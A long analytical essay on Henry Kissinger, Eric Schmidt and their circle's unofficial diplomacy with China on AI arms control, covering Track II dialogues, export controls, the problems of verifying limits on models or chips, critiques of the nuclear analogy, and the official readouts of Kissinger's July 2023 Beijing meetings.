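# Kissinger, Schmidt and unofficial diplomacy with China on AI risk

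## Who Kissinger and Schmidt were to Beijing, and how unofficial diplomacy works

Henry Kissinger, who directed American foreign policy under Presidents Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford, spent part of his last years trying to get the United States and China to talk about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). At 100, he was still trying to start AI arms limitation talks between the two countries (Nixon Foundation, 2025). His closest partner was Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. They and a handful of other Americans wanted AI arms control modeled on nuclear agreements, with states agreeing to limit how they build, spread or use AI.

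None of them held office. They made their case in books and essays, in meetings with Xi Jinping and senior Chinese officials, and in a closed dialogue whose Chinese host was the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA). Kissinger died in November 2023, two weeks after Xi and President Joe Biden endorsed official talks on AI. Officials from the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024, and in September 2026 Xi and President Donald Trump agreed on a new channel, the Super Intelligence Dialogue. It is hard to establish whether the private effort helped bring about the official one, partly because of Kissinger's standing with his hosts and partly because unofficial diplomacy leaves so few written records.

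### The "old friend"

In July 1971, when Washington and Beijing had no diplomatic relations, Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, feigned illness on a visit to Pakistan and flew secretly to Beijing. Newsday (2023) dated his special relationship with China from that trip. The declassified record, which Burr (2002) edited for the National Security Archive, shows how important Taiwan was to the talks. Premier Zhou Enlai called the prospect of diplomatic relations hopeful only after Kissinger told him that the United States was not advocating "two Chinas" or "one China, one Taiwan". Nixon went to China the following February.

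Beijing called Kissinger an "old friend of the Chinese people" from then on. The phrase is closer to a title than a compliment. More than 600 people from 123 countries received it between 1956 and 2011, according to The Diplomat's *What It Means to Be an ‘Old Friend of the Chinese People’* (2023), a critical account written after Kissinger's death. A 1995 official Chinese handbook recommended making friends with foreigners who had social prestige, economic power, academic achievements or political influence. Richard Solomon, a former US official who studied Chinese negotiators for the RAND Corporation in 1985, found that "friendship" implied a strong obligation to support China.

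By this account, Kissinger kept his side of the bargain. After the killings around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, he wrote that "a crackdown was inevitable" and lobbied Congress against sanctions. His access to Chinese leaders made him more valuable to the corporate boards he sat on and brought business to his consulting firm, Kissinger Associates. Hong Kong Free Press (2023), citing Chinese state television, reported that he had visited China more than 100 times since 1971. In July 2023, Xi received him in the guesthouse where Kissinger had once met Zhou.

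His hosts had reasons to receive him warmly whatever he came to talk about, so a warm reception is weak evidence that they shared his worries about AI. None of this bears on whether he was right about it.

### The circle around him

Kissinger became interested in AI in his nineties, almost by accident. In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, his 2018 essay for *The Atlantic*, he wrote that he was about to skip a session on it at a transatlantic conference when the speaker began describing a program that would soon challenge the world's champions at the board game Go. The program had learned by playing against itself, and Kissinger wondered what such machines would do to history. *Henry Kissinger's Last Crusade*, a 2021 interview in TIME, adds that Schmidt persuaded him to attend the lecture. TIME dates the conference to 2016, while Kissinger's essay implies 2015. The earlier date fits better, since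 the program, AlphaGo, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, some months before that year's conference.

The two men already knew each other. While running Google, Schmidt had invited Kissinger to its headquarters, where Kissinger told the staff that the company was "a threat to the world's civilization", according to Fortune (2026). Schmidt later set up seminars for him with four or five people every three or four weeks. Daniel Huttenlocher, dean of the computing college at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), joined at the end of that period, and the three met every Sunday afternoon for a year to write *The Age of AI* (2021).

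Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, was the third author of Kissinger's last book, *Genesis*, which came out about a year after Kissinger died, according to Michigan Public's *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025). Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, joined Kissinger in pressing for talks with China. Mundie and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, chaired the American side of the CPIFA dialogue.

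Schmidt had done nothing comparable to Kissinger's 1971 trip to Beijing. Still, the 1995 handbook's list of desirable friends describes him and the rest of the circle rather well: two technology executives, two prominent academics and a former cabinet member. This is an inference from the handbook and isn't evidence of what any of them did in Beijing.

Kissinger told TIME that when he was a graduate student, worried professors from Harvard, MIT and Caltech met most Saturday afternoons to discuss what to do about nuclear weapons, and that they came up with the idea of arms control. He likewise wanted "a number of little groups that ask questions" about AI. Schmidt added that such groups already existed in several places, including China, and that somebody needed to connect them.

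### How an unofficial dialogue works

Diplomats use "Track I" for talks between serving officials, who speak for their governments, and "Track II" for dialogue between private citizens, often former officials, scholars or executives. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term "Track Two diplomacy" in the early 1980s. Peter Jones, who studies the practice at the University of Ottawa, thinks the word "diplomacy" may have been a mistake. People in Track II "do not represent the state and should not try to", he wrote in *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (Global Brief, 2015).

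Track 1.5 is a hybrid in which government officials take part in a private capacity alongside outside experts, as the US Institute of Peace (USIP) defines it. Chinese government agencies and the Asia Society, an American non-profit, took part in a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing in August 2026, with AI on the agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

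A US–China Track II dialogue usually has a host from each country. The American host tends to be a think tank, a university or a non-profit. The Chinese host can be much closer to political power. For example, the Aspen Strategy Group ran its November 2023 dialogue in San Francisco jointly with the Communist Party's Central Party School, according to the Aspen Institute's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue 2023* (2023). Kissinger had co-chaired an early US–China Track II dialogue with Tang Jiaxuan, a former Chinese state councillor, according to Beijing Review (2023).

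The hosts then choose whom to invite. Jones explains that they often pick retired senior officials because bureaucracies distrust ideas from outside, and a former colleague can get an idea heard. He adds that there are few such people and they tend to think alike, while a more independent group may have fresher ideas but nobody in government who will listen to them.

Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, a handbook for organisers, expect Chinese participants to have closer government connections on average than American participants. These connections may limit what the Chinese participants can say, and they change how others should interpret it. A former senior US official told DefenseScoop, for its May 2024 report *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, that someone at every meeting was probably assigned to collect information on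 the Americans. The official did not mind, saying that the Americans wanted to share information anyway and that an intelligence report would get it to Beijing faster.

That official belonged to a dialogue on military AI, and DefenseScoop's report describes its work in unusual detail. The group spent a long time on definitions because the Chinese side understood "lethal autonomous weapons" differently, which had led the two sides to misunderstand each other. It also ran role-plays between imaginary countries. In one, a fault in a weapon's algorithm caused it to kill the other country's pilot. The participants quickly saw that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the militaries had already done a lot of work on testing and transparency. They then went on to draft standards for testing.

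Organisers protect these talks with the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they learn but not reveal who said it. Some organisers also keep participants' names from the public, though Guest and colleagues think that hiding them from governments would be neither possible nor desirable. The public often gets a readout, a short summary that a government or institute writes to suit itself. Occasionally the talks also produce a joint text, such as the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), which came out of off-the-record meetings in Beijing.

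Ideas reach governments by several routes. USIP lists confidential briefings and memos, as well as speeches, op-eds and interviews for the wider public. The American members of the military AI dialogue met Pentagon officials before leaving for Thailand and planned to meet them again on their return. One participant described a less formal route, which is to visit old colleagues and "debrief over a beer".

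Governments also use unofficial talks to test ideas. China cut off military talks in 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the National Security Council, said in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that her side floated ideas about the level and topics of renewed talks in Track II dialogues, then negotiated them through formal channels. The Wire China (2024) reported that in early November 2023, a week before Biden met Xi, Pentagon and White House officials asked a group of retired American officers to sound out their Chinese counterparts in Beijing.

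Even then, the participants have no binding instructions and can promise nothing. Their governments can disown the results, which is a large part of the attraction. "We are not the government," said R. David Edelman, a former US official and a participant in a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He counted the governments' "total deniability" as an advantage. But according to an account that Jones quotes, George Shultz, Secretary of State under Ronald Reagan, more than once had his diplomats tell a foreign government that Washington had nothing to do with a private initiative, because he feared that it would confuse others about American policy.

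The Kissinger circle's channel was one of many. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, wrote in September 2026 that Concordia AI, an organisation that follows AI safety in China, counts 12 unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West. The count covers all Western countries, so the American share may be smaller. According to Brookings (2025), the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security had been running since October 2019, more than three years before Kissinger's July 2023 visit to Beijing. Brookings described its organisers as working discreetly, in part so that the two governments would gain confidence in dealing with each other directly, which was much the same as Kissinger's aim.

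### Chips and hawks

Export controls come up in almost every argument about talking to China on AI. These US rules, which Washington began tightening in October 2022, restrict sales to China of advanced chips and the tools for making them. Developers train the most capable AI models on large numbers of these chips, so the rules affect how fast Chinese laboratories can advance.

Washington tightened its trade controls in the autumn of 2023, even as the two governments were preparing the summit at which they endorsed AI talks, Gupta (2024) wrote in *US-China Effort to Set 'Guardrails' Back on Track for Now*. Beijing has since accused Washington of using a "Cold War playbook" to hold Chinese AI down, NPR reported in September 2026. By October, China had AI export controls of its own, which Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* covered that month.

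A China hawk here is someone who thinks the United States should treat China mainly as an adversary and use pressure to keep its lead in AI. Hawks tend to distrust long talks with Beijing, whether official or unofficial. Kimmel, who does not share their conclusion, reports their view that China has little reason to make concessions and may gain from prolonging the talks.

### What can count as evidence

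Published essays and books show what Kissinger and his friends wanted, and official agreements show what the governments accepted. It is harder to know whether a private conversation changed an official's mind in between.

Readouts are the quickest source and the most selective. The BBC's *Xi Jinping meets Henry Kissinger as US seeks to defrost China ties* (2023) reported that Chinese statements after Kissinger's meetings in July 2023 quoted him as calling himself a "friend of China". He may well have said so, but the Chinese side chose which of his sentences to publish. The State Department stressed that he had gone of his own accord and said only that it "would not be surprised" if he briefed it afterwards.

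Participants know more, but they also have reason to claim credit. One told DefenseScoop that AI probably would not have been among the results of the November 2023 summit without Track II dialogues. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general in the same dialogue, told NPR that years of quiet Track II work had made possible the two leaders' 2024 agreement to keep decisions on nuclear weapons in human hands. Both may be right, but neither was speaking of Kissinger's circle, and it is very hard to isolate one channel's share of the credit when several work on the same governments in the same years. Jones is more careful about the nuclear deal with Iran. He thinks Track II probably did not cause the deal but did help to prepare it, and he can point to people who attended the private meetings and later took part in the official talks.

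Kissinger's account of his first session with Zhou shows that memoirs can be unreliable. He wrote in 1979 that Taiwan had come up "only briefly", but Burr found that about nine pages of the 46-page American transcript include discussion of it. Most of the papers in Burr's collection became public in 2001, thirty years after the trip, and China's archives remain largely closed. Outsiders have no comparable transcript of the conversations on AI.

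Critics have the opposite problem, because they seldom see inside a closed dialogue. They can judge it by its published results and by what became of earlier agreements with Beijing, but they cannot know what it prevented or prepared. Kimmel's small poll gives some idea of how far the two perspectives differ. He asked seven former US officials with experience of official talks with China, and six people from Track II and AI safety work, to rate twelve possible topics for government talks on AI. Both groups thought cooperation valuable. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. The poll proves little, because it covered only thirteen people, drawn largely from Kimmel's contacts, but the difference is in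 the direction one would expect.

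## The written argument for AI arms control between the United States and China

In his first essay on AI, *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018), Kissinger worried that AI would produce results nobody intended, change how people think and what they value, and reach conclusions it could not explain. He complained that governments were more likely to look into AI's uses in security and intelligence than its effect on "the human condition", and he asked Washington only to consider a presidential commission of eminent thinkers. The essay did not mention China or arms control, but by 2023 he was asking the American and Chinese presidents to discuss AI's security uses.

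### From doubt to a proposal

Kissinger at first doubted that arms control would work for AI. At MIT on 28 February 2019, the columnist Thomas Friedman asked him whether his experience with nuclear weapons made him see a similar need to regulate AI. According to The Tech's *Henry Kissinger speaks at College of Computing celebration* (2019), he answered that arms control had been a "theory of numbers", in which each country reduced its number of weapons. He said this had required transparency, which he thought "would be very hard to establish" for AI, where "the other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons".

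Kissinger gave his reasoning in *The Metamorphosis*, an essay he wrote with Schmidt and Huttenlocher for The Atlantic in August 2019. A country can tell a rival how many missiles it has without making them less dangerous. But a new tactic that an AI system has worked out in simulation is worth most while the rival knows nothing about it, and disclosing it in negotiations would lose that advantage. The three concluded that control would become "elusive, if not impossible". They expected states to hide what they had, and asked whether fear of weapons "of unknowable potency" would tempt a state to strike first.

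*The Age of AI* (2021) recommends several steps for rival powers, most of which avoid the transparency problem because they don't require anyone to count anything. Gardels quotes the main ones in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*. Leaders of rival countries should speak regularly and work out where their military doctrines correspond. Nuclear powers should review their "fail-safe" systems for protection against cyberattack. Adversaries should agree on ways to give leaders more time to decide in a crisis, and human beings should keep the final decision on using advanced weapons. The exception is non-proliferation, which seems to require knowing who has what. The book calls on the major AI powers to stop "aspiring acquirers" from developing AI for "unacceptably destructive purposes", using diplomacy and "the threat of force".

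In November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Kissinger told a forum at Washington National Cathedral that AI was the new frontier of arms control. Without limits, he said, "it is simply a mad race for some catastrophe". In *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger*, Ignatius recorded what Kissinger thought Biden should tell Xi: that the two of them could destroy the world by their decisions on AI-driven warfare, that neither could win a unilateral advantage, and that they should therefore start by agreeing not to fight "a high-tech war against each other". Each country would then set up a small institution to inform its leaders about the dangers, and the two institutions might stay in touch. These institutions resembled the "little groups" Kissinger had described to TIME a year earlier, except that they would report to heads of state.

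When someone at the forum asked whether he was optimistic, he said he was, "in the sense that if we don't solve it, it'll literally destroy us". That is a reason to think AI arms control is necessary, but at MIT he had doubted that it was possible. Fortune (2023) reported that by May 2023 he was saying that powers like America and China had always ended up fighting, but that mutually assured destruction and AI made this case different. He had changed his mind about the stakes, and so about what was worth attempting. He did not publish an answer to the objection he had raised at MIT, and he repeated it in print later that year.

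Kissinger worked on *Genesis*, his posthumous book, in the same period as his article with Allison, so it isn't evidence of any later change. Schmidt has said that Kissinger led the writing and finished the last chapter in the week before he died, according to EDRM's *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*. The book has a broader subject than the article: Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt (2024) included chapters on politics, prosperity and science as well as on security and strategy. It is also harder on China than Kissinger's reputation would suggest. American Diplomacy's (2025) review pointed to the book's emphasis on China's use of AI for mass surveillance and predictive policing. Their case for talking to Beijing evidently did not depend on approving of how it uses AI.

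In *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a Foreign Affairs essay, the same three men looked beyond the rivalry between the two countries. They thought shared norms could still provide some stability as long as the main actors were human, even if AI advised them. If AI became a practically independent political and military actor, they expected the balance of power to give way to "a new, uncharted disequilibrium".

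### The argument of October 2023

*The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) is the fullest statement of the case. Foreign Affairs published it on 13 October 2023, a month before a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in San Francisco gave Biden and Xi a chance to meet. Kissinger and Allison wrote it after two years of discussions with technology leaders.

Kissinger and Allison begin with the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union were trying to defeat each other by every means short of all-out war, yet they discovered "islands of shared interests". Neither wanted other countries to get the bomb. Each wanted the other to keep its weapons away from terrorists and rogue actors, so they told each other how they secured their own. They stopped testing in the atmosphere to protect their citizens from fallout, and they informally agreed not to interfere with each other's surveillance.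 Treaties to limit missile defenses and launchers followed in the 1970s, and reductions came later. Kissinger and Allison stress that the two sides found some of these shared interests while each was still doing all it could to achieve superiority. This matters to their case because it means rivals don't have to reach a stalemate before they can agree on anything.

Kissinger and Allison also use nuclear history to reject some proposals for controlling AI. In 1946, the United States proposed to transfer its atomic weapons to a UN authority and forbid every country from building its own. The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, rejected the plan. Kissinger and Allison see the same mistake in Elon Musk's demand for a six-month pause in AI development, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to abolish AI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus's call for a global body to control it, because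 each would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. They write that no great power has ever forgone a technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. Their version of arms control therefore assumes that both countries will keep building AI.

Kissinger and Graham Allison acknowledged that AI differs from nuclear weapons in important ways. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies are driving AI, and the two men expected those companies to give too little weight to national interests. A rival can count nuclear weapons, but AI develops in people's minds and in laboratories, and its deployment is hard to observe. Nuclear arms control also took decades, and they thought AI was moving too fast for lengthy negotiations. They wanted restraints in place before countries built AI into their security structures and before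 machines began to set their own objectives, which some experts then expected within five years.

They put the United States and China first because they believed no other country had the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models. This gave the two countries a "narrow window of opportunity" to agree on guidelines. They thought a global order would eventually be necessary, but that the two countries could begin it.

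They wanted Biden and Xi to meet privately and discuss how each personally assessed the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it was keeping its companies from exporting risks. The presidents should then create an advisory group of American and Chinese AI scientists and others, modeled on Track II diplomacy. Formal negotiations would come later, first among the countries with advanced AI programs, with the aim of creating an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. At home, they wanted a national commission to propose mandatory safeguards, including stress tests for extreme risks before a company releases a model.

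Although their article has "arms control" in its title, Kissinger and Allison do not say which models or uses the two countries would limit, or how either would check on the other. They propose talks and leave the terms to the participants. That is defensible as a first step, but nobody can judge the agreement they had in mind because they never described one.

The plan is also hard to reconcile with its own premises. It ends with an international agency, though it rejects a global governing body as incompatible with sovereignty. This need not be a contradiction, since an inspectorate would be much weaker than the body proposed in the 1946 plan, but the agency's authority is left unspecified. Timing is a bigger problem. The plan is meant to avoid lengthy negotiations, yet it moves from a summit to an advisory group, then to formal negotiations and finally to an agency. McNamara (2024), in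 *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, points out that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took about 25 years to negotiate and bring into force.

### Allison's second version

Allison returned to the subject in 2024 after a summer workshop of the Aspen Strategy Group, a gathering of former officials and executives. In *The National Insecurity of AI*, he reported that the American national security community was "virtually unanimous" that the United States must remain the leader in AI, and he did not dissent. He also reported that many strategists called talking to China about the risks a fool's errand, and he disagreed with them.

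He again drew his evidence from the Cold War, when the United States developed permissive action links, electronic locks that prevented anyone from using its nuclear weapons without the president's authorization. Once the Soviet Union also had the bomb, the United States had an interest in the Soviets developing equivalent locks, because each side was safer if the other had firm control of its weapons.

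Allison now put less weight on the analogy as a whole. In 2023, he and Kissinger had called the differences between AI and nuclear weapons "at least as significant as the similarities". A year later he thought the differences "more salient", mainly because private companies own the chips, choose which models to train and employ the people who understand them. He called proposals to nationalize the AI companies "sheer fantasy". Unless there was a catastrophe, he expected the government to be no more successful at limiting AI over the next decade than it had been at limiting social media.

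If Washington cannot limit American companies, it has little to offer Beijing in return for limits on Chinese ones. This is a serious problem for his proposal, and he doesn't address it. That November, at a Harvard event on *Genesis*, he and Schmidt still urged cooperative frameworks inspired by Cold War nuclear agreements, according to Russia Matters.

### When arms control works

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre concluded that attempts to restrict weapons succeed or fail depending on whether states want a limit and whether they can keep one. States weigh a weapon's military value against what Lamberth and Scharre call its "horribleness", meaning its cruelty, its indiscriminate effects or its danger to political stability, and the military value tends to outweigh the horribleness. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical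 weapons, yet most of the world has renounced chemical weapons while nuclear disarmament remains out of reach, because nuclear weapons are uniquely useful politically.

States can more easily keep an arms limit when it is clear, they are able to comply, they can verify that others are complying, and few countries have to take part. The Kissinger–Allison proposal does well on the last condition because it calls for an agreement between the United States and China, and much of Cold War arms control also needed only two countries to agree. Lamberth and Scharre think it may be easier to ban a weapon before militaries come to rely on it, which supports Kissinger and Allison's urgency.

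A general ban on military AI would be hard to agree because many armed forces expect AI to be a "game-changing" technology. It would also be unclear what the ban covered. Lamberth and Scharre compare it to nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization". A workable agreement has to name a particular use and define it carefully. Before the First World War, states outlawed poison gas released from projectiles, but Germany made its first large chlorine attack, at Ypres, from canisters, which the rule technically allowed. Kissinger and Allison's phrase "the most dangerous advances and applications of AI" would leave far more room for such loopholes.

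Lamberth and Scharre also found that an agreement's legal status makes little difference to its success. States mostly comply because they fear that a rival will respond to a violation in kind. This helps the case for starting with informal understandings between two leaders. But fear of retaliation deters violations only if each side can detect the other's.

### A cap on missiles and a cap on models

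Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use the example of land-based long-range missiles in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). By the 1970s, the superpowers were putting these missiles in hardened underground silos in remote areas, while they launched civilian space rockets above ground, so a silo was hard to mistake for anything else. In the arms limitation treaties of that decade, each side relied on its own intelligence to check the other. A country that wanted to exceed an agreed limit by a hundred missiles would have to build them and dig a hundred silos under its rival's satellites. Its government would own every one, so there would be no doubt about who was responsible.

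An agreement between the United States and China to ban AI models above a certain level of ability would be hard to verify. Trained models are files, so satellites cannot count them, and a weapon that contains a banned model may look exactly like one that doesn't. Inspectors could examine the software, but Lamberth and Scharre observe that a state could update it after they left, much faster than it could build another missile. To prevent this, inspectors would have to monitor the software continuously, or engineers would have to build the limit into the hardware. Inspectors who saw enough to be confident that a state was complying would also see a lot that it had good reason to keep secret. Vaynman and Volpe expect that inspectors would need access to algorithms, training data and plans for using the model.

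Arms control is harder for AI because models can be copied. Every extra missile takes factories, materials and time, whereas a second copy of a model takes almost none of these. Running a model also needs much less computing power than training it. Lamberth and Scharre note that open-source equivalents of OpenAI's GPT-3 and DALL·E appeared after 14 and 15 months, and that Meta's LLaMA model leaked despite the company's efforts to restrict it. Private companies owned all three models. A government could sign an agreement in good faith and then find that one of its companies had lost control of a model it had promised to limit.

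For arms control, a model somewhat resembles a missile only during training. When Lamberth and Scharre wrote, developers trained the leading models by running thousands of specialized chips for weeks. Chips are physical objects, and a few countries control essential steps in making them. The two governments could therefore count chips and large training runs instead of finished models. Several Cold War treaties took a similar approach, limiting whole classes of missiles, including conventional ones, because a limit on nuclear-armed missiles alone would have been harder to verify.

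Unlike a cap on missiles, though, a cap on computing power becomes looser as developers find ways to get the same results with less. From 2012 to 2021, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance on ImageNet, a database for testing image recognition, halved every nine months. At that rate, a developer would need only one-sixteenth as much after three years, so a limit of 16,000 chips would allow a model that had once required 256,000. The rate may be different for other kinds of AI, but if efficiency improved steadily at all, the two governments would have to keep lowering the cap to maintain the same limit on what AI could do.

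A rival probably couldn't verify some of the most valuable limits. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of restrictions on AI in nuclear command and control. The 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons is one such limit, so it depends on each government's own interest in keeping it.

Kissinger was mostly right at MIT. The two governments could perhaps verify a limit on large training runs for a few years, if they accepted considerable intrusion. They would find it very hard to verify a limit on how each uses its existing models.

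### Asking for help while withholding chips

During the San Francisco summit, *AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023), published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, questioned the Kissinger–Allison proposal. Washington wanted Beijing's help in stopping the spread of dangerous AI while denying China the chips it needed to develop its own AI. The article called it "an unlikely proposition" that the United States could do both.

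The article traces the problem to two meanings of "containment". In the Cold War sense, containment keeps an important technology from a rival, which was the aim of the October 2022 export controls. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, uses the word to mean keeping the dangers of AI under control for everyone's sake. This requires help from China, the target of the other kind of containment. Beijing had already responded to the chip controls by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals the semiconductor industry uses. Kissinger and Allison do not mention the export controls, which were a year old when their article appeared, and say only that China lags in the technology for making advanced chips.

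Verification makes the dilemma worse. Chips are the easiest part of AI to count, so a verifiable agreement would probably require China to report its stock of advanced chips to the United States, which was trying to keep that stock small.

Allison's 2024 paper contains a partial reply. Each superpower would have preferred to be the only one with nuclear weapons. Failing that, each preferred two nuclear powers to several, so they worked together to stop the spread while still competing. Pressure and cooperation can evidently coexist. But the Soviet Union already had the bomb when it helped keep others from getting it, so it was protecting a privilege it shared with the United States. The precedent's application to AI depends on whether Beijing thinks it is already among the leading AI powers or that Washington is trying to shut it out. The chip controls give it reason to believe the second.

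Niall Ferguson, the historian who wrote the foreword to *Genesis*, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) that China needs limits now because it is behind. His main example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that found serious flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. For some months, the United States had such a model and China did not, which left China vulnerable to attack. Ferguson wants the two countries to use their joint lead to set up a non-proliferation regime for such models.

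American officials told Ignatius that China would not discuss limiting nuclear weapons until it reached parity with the United States and Russia, which suggests that it may not negotiate over AI while it is behind. Ferguson himself says that the Soviets were not ready to discuss limits until they had caught up. A government that feels vulnerable may also try to catch up faster, or act before its position gets worse, and Ferguson fears that Beijing could move against Taiwan. There would also be very little time to put his arms control regime in place. He cites Anthropic's estimate that open-source models, foreign programs and others would match Mythos within six to 18 months. In June 2026, three months before Trump and Xi agreed on the Super Intelligence Dialogue, he saw little sign of an arms control agreement.

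### Whether the nuclear comparison misleads

Vaynman and Volpe think the nuclear parallel has technical problems as well as political ones. States have managed to regulate some technologies with both civilian and military uses. Nuclear technology was unusually well suited to inspection because it was confined to a small part of the economy, so an inspector in a nuclear power plant learned almost nothing about a country's tanks or aircraft. AI is spreading through the whole economy and the armed forces at once, and the civilian and military versions are often nearly identical. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to see so much that no state would let them in. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. They consider an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed for the large general-purpose models, and Kissinger and Allison's plan leads to roughly that kind of agency.

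Vaynman and Volpe also doubt that an agreement between two countries would be enough. The European Union and others have significant AI capabilities, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may matter as much as governments. They would prefer a cartel of leading states and companies, which would set standards to make military AI recognizable, such as digital watermarks or separate hardware, and press outsiders to adopt them. The cartel would also regularly audit its members' military systems, but if states are as secretive as Vaynman and Volpe say, it's not obvious why they would agree to this.

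In Carnegie Council's *AI & Warfare* (2024), Scharre also urged caution about applying ideas such as arms races and deterrence to AI. McNamara is more sympathetic to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. He thinks governments could track the chips used to train AI much as they track weapons-grade uranium, and that a treaty might stigmatize especially dangerous uses of AI, although he grants that AI is much easier to replicate than a nuclear weapon. He sees more immediate promise in reciprocal risk reduction, in which one power takes a voluntary step and tries to persuade the others to match it. He thinks the European Union, which is behind in AI and would benefit from a slower race, is the most likely to go first.

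Kissinger and Allison never claimed that AI and nuclear weapons were the same. They wrote that "History is not a cookbook" and listed the main differences themselves. Those differences seriously weaken the case for a cap, which needs verification, but matter less for an exchange of safety methods, which mostly doesn't. The United States gained from better locks on Soviet nuclear weapons whether or not it could inspect them, and it would likewise gain if Chinese laboratories were better at keeping dangerous models from thieves and terrorists.

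The collection by Kreps and colleagues that contains Vaynman and Volpe's critique also includes support for this narrower kind of cooperation. James Fearon argues there that the most serious threat from highly capable AI is that it could put weapons of mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups, which both governments have reason to fear. Karl Mueller recommends that the United States and China talk about reducing AI risks, in the hope of making the status quo a little more palatable to both. Neither suggestion requires anyone to count models. But this kind of cooperation is less ambitious than the term "arms control" implies. Locks on nuclear weapons made unauthorized use less likely, but they did not stop either side from building more missiles.

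## Kissinger's July 2023 visit to Beijing and the access of his circle

Kissinger had a chance to raise the proposal with Xi in person three months before he and Allison published it. He arrived in Beijing on Monday 17 July 2023, aged 100. He met China's defense minister on Tuesday, its top diplomat on Wednesday and Xi on Thursday, and the Chinese government issued a statement on each meeting. The best evidence that he discussed AI is half a sentence about his meeting with the top diplomat.

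Both governments had expected Kissinger's visit, although the BBC called it a surprise. A source told the South China Morning Post that the trip had been planned for months and that Kissinger would share his impressions with the US government on his return, according to Radio Free Asia's *Kissinger meets China’s President Xi*. The White House also knew about the trip in advance, its spokesman John Kirby said in Bloomberg's *China enlists Kissinger to translate as US talks hit brick wall*.

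### Three days of meetings

Li Shangfu, the defense minister, received Kissinger on 18 July. Li said that China's peaceful development was a blessing for the world and that the United States should make "a right strategic judgment", according to *Defense minister* (2023), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. He also complained that some people in the United States had failed to "meet China halfway". Deccan Herald (2023) quoted Kissinger's reply that the two countries should "eliminate misunderstandings, coexist peacefully and avoid confrontation". The reported remarks concerned the two countries and their armed forces in general. Bloomberg's account of the meeting does not mention AI, though Kissinger had been warning for months about AI-driven warfare and this might seem the likeliest meeting for the subject to come up.

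On 19 July Kissinger met Wang Yi, head of the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Taiwan and American policy took up most of the published exchange. Wang said that nobody could transform China, let alone contain it, and that Washington should openly oppose Taiwanese independence. Kissinger called "one China" a serious American commitment under the Shanghai Communiqué, the 1972 joint document he had helped negotiate. AI appears only in the last line of Global Times' *Wang Yi meets Kissinger, saying US’ China policy needs Kissinger’s diplomatic wisdom* (2023), which reports that the two men "exchanged views on artificial intelligence and the Ukraine crisis".

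Xi met Kissinger the next day at the Diaoyutai State Guesthouse. The official readout, *Xi Jinping Meets with Former U.S. Secretary of State Henry A. Kissinger* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2023), begins with Xi's compliments to Kissinger on his recent birthday and his many visits. Xi said the two countries were again at a crossroads, and he hoped Kissinger and other "visionary people" would help bring relations back on track. Kissinger thanked him for choosing the same villa as in 1971, and spoke about the Shanghai Communiqué and the importance of the one-China principle to China. Wang also attended. AI does not appear in the readout, in the state news agency's report, *Xi meets with Henry Kissinger* (Xinhua, 2023), or in the much longer Global Times article, *Xi hails Kissinger's role in ties* (Chen, 2023).

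### AI in the readouts

Several other outlets reported that Kissinger and Wang had discussed AI. CGTN (2023) said they discussed "issues concerning the Ukraine crisis and artificial intelligence", and China Daily (2023) used almost the same words. Caixin Global (2023), a business publication, listed the topics as Taiwan, Ukraine and AI in captions to photographs from the Foreign Ministry. The wording is so similar that all of them were probably working from one ministry statement, in which case they count as a single source.

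Western reporters seem to have known only what the ministry told them. Newser, in a digest of reports by the Associated Press, CNN and The Wall Street Journal, wrote that officials said Kissinger had discussed "the war in Ukraine and artificial intelligence", but it did not say with whom. The pairing with Ukraine suggests the meeting with Wang, though a quick reader could easily conclude it was Xi because the digest opens with him. The BBC, Radio Free Asia and Tsui (2023), in *What Xi’s meeting with ‘old friend’ Kissinger says about US-China relations*, all covered the meeting with Xi without mentioning AI.

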